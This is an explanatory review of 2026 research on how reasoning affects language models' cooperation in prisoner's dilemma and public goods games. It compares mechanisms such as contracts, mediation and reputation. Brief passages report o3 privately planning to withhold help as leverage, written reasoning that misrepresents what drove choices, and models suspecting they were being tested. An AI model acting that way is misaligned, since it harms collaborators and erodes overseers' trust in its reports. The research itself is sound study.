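The players proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the difference in points between universal defection and universal cooperation these mechanisms recovered.

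| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 80% |

These are averages over every match-up, including games with GPT-4o, which scored worst. In a simulation where higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others, repetition, mediation and contracts each recovered at least 99% of the difference, while single-round play recovered 2%. Self-interested models can therefore cooperate almost fully if the rules reward it.

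Reasoning made little difference to Gemini in any of these settings. In single-round play, Gemini almost never cooperated even without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly lower its cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 1.77 points a round both with and without reasoning, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1. Across the four repeated games, it recovered 63% of the difference with reasoning and 65% without. Reasoning seemed to help only with reputation, where it raised the figure from 20% to 28%, but the margin of error was about 15 percentage points. Gemini was the only model that played without writing any reasoning. Qwen3 30B, the other newer model that Tewolde and colleagues classify as non-reasoning, answered with CoT.

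It is also unclear how much of the defection is the models' default behavior, because the prompt told them to maximize their own points. Pal and colleagues found that one such sentence can produce near-constant defection even in models that give no explanation. By contrast, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports that several models still cooperated more than people, even with prompts meant to discourage game-theoretic reasoning. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners, a difference that most of the models did not reproduce.

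### Where reasoning supports cooperation

If reasoning simply made models selfish, it should lower cooperation everywhere. Several experiments from 2026 found that it can raise cooperation when cooperation pays.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest case in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told models that the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma made decisions "X% similar" to their own. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability X% and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, cooperating earns 2 × X% on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when X is above 50.

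Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort. At the highest, it switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at around 50% similarity. At low effort, the switch was spread over several levels of similarity. More reasoning thus meant less cooperation just below the threshold and more just above it. When the researchers increased the benefits of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, three models began to cooperate at correspondingly lower similarity.

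Each of these rates is based on only ten answers, and the models did not always reason well about where the score came from. In a later test, only two of the five models largely ignored a similarity score based on coin tosses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini never responded to similarity and defected even when the score was 100%.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a partner's strategy influenced three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) more than it influenced non-reasoning models. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is always the better choice, the reasoning models cooperated 100% of the time and the non-reasoning models did not. The reasoning models are also newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

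When Pal and colleagues raised the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less, as theory recommends. Both models reason before answering, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not adjust. However, neither GPT-5's strategy nor Gemini's was an equilibrium of these games.

The evidence on planning is weaker. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had three small models draw up a plan every five rounds, criticize it and revise it. In each tournament, six copies of one model played the prisoner's dilemma as individuals, in two teams that played only against each other, or in teams whose members also played among themselves.

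| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when they played both rivals and teammates, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. But all the players used planning and self-critique, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those prompts. The stated goal also changed, from the highest personal score to the highest group score or both, which could explain much of the difference. Cogito answered questions about the game least accurately and cooperated most, which fits the view that better understanding lowers cooperation.

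Removing reasoning can also make play much less steady. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of four social dilemmas, reports that in one of them Llama 4 Scout without reasoning cooperated in 100% of decisions when shown no past rounds, 0.2% when shown one, 99.3% when shown three and none when shown five. With 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate averaged 66.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with two runs of nearly full cooperation and one of nearly full defection. Variation between runs was much smaller with CoT. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the opposite in most of their games, so CoT does not reliably raise or lower run-to-run variance.

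### Calculation, recall or training

The simplest explanation for the drop in cooperation is that reasoning helps a model work out its incentives, which favor defection in a one-round dilemma. If so, reasoning should produce cooperation in Harmony, in long repeated games and under a good contract, and broadly it does. In CoopEval, models most often said they cooperated under these arrangements to maximize their own payoff or play an equilibrium, rather than to help others.

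Calculation alone cannot explain why reasoning lowers cooperation. It leads to defection only if the player cares solely about its own points, a goal GPT-4o adopted without being told to. Reasoning models also sometimes miscalculate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), models worked on a joint task in which they lost nothing by helping others and unconditional help was the best policy. OpenAI's o3 nonetheless reasoned as if the task were a market, and it planned to withhold help or use it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

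A second possibility is that reasoning leads a model to recall a textbook answer. In the punishment experiment, defecting players appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32.3 percentage points more often than cooperative players did, and to free-riding 28.2 points more often. A model could produce such arguments from memory. But a model that only recalled "defect in a prisoner's dilemma" would not change its threshold when the payoffs changed, as Gemini did, or cooperate fully in Harmony. Recall may matter more for older models, and for prompts that name the game or state its equilibrium.

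These stated reasons may also be misleading. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that GLM 5.3 differed noticeably from other models when deciding whether to give preferred tasks to one counterparty, but its written reasoning did not clearly attribute this to the relevant fact about that counterparty. The models also sometimes wrote that they might be in a test, which could change their behavior.

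Training is the hardest explanation to test. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models' immediate answers generous, while reasoning methods carry over a competitive approach from zero-sum games such as poker. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful for CoT, which Wei and colleagues developed on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Tewolde and colleagues speculate instead that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, so the non-reasoning models' immediate answers may already reflect earlier reasoning. That would explain why Gemini defects without reasoning and GPT-4o, an older model, often does not. None of these studies included a proper test, which would give reasoning training to some copies of one model and compare all the copies under a prompt that sets no goal.

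### Whether defection is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether this drop in cooperation is a failure. Li and Shirado see it as a lack of social intelligence because groups of reasoning models earn much less. Tewolde and colleagues take the standard game theory view that rational players should defect in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game played once, unless something links their decisions or changes the payoffs. On this view, a model told to maximize its own points makes an error when it cooperates, and reasoning that leads it to defect corrects it.

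The same reply applies to defection in a known last round. Defecting from the first round is much harder to defend, because it makes sense only if the partner would soon defect anyway. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a partner who plays grim, constant defection earns 14 points, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the last earns 32. GPT-5 followed this last pattern in its ten-round games.

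Whether low group earnings count as a failure depends on who is choosing the prompt. In the four-player public goods game, a single player cannot rescue the group by contributing, and it loses 50 points by doing so whatever the others do. Someone who controls only one player among strangers would therefore prefer a prompt that makes it defect. But when a developer runs all four players with the same model and prompt, each player earns 200 points if all contribute and 100 if all defect, so a prompt that makes every copy defect is plainly worse for that developer.

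Decision theories also disagree about how a player should act against a copy of itself. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only the effects of its choice, and it should defect because it cannot affect the copy's simultaneous choice. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence of what the copy will do, which favors cooperation if the two are similar enough. Kundu and colleagues do not claim to settle the question, but they consider the evidential argument more relevant to AI systems than to people because two AI players may run the same model. Li and Shirado's prompts did not say who the other players were, so their models had no basis for using this argument.

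Defection is easiest to call a failure when a game has no known end. If everyone in the four-player game contributes until someone stops and then never contributes again, a player who keeps contributing earns 200 points a round. One who stops earns 250 once and 100 in each later round, so contributing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of such a game, so individual players in the o1 groups that contributed only 19% of the time were not necessarily making mistakes. But those groups missed an equilibrium in which each player would have earned about 1.7 times as much.
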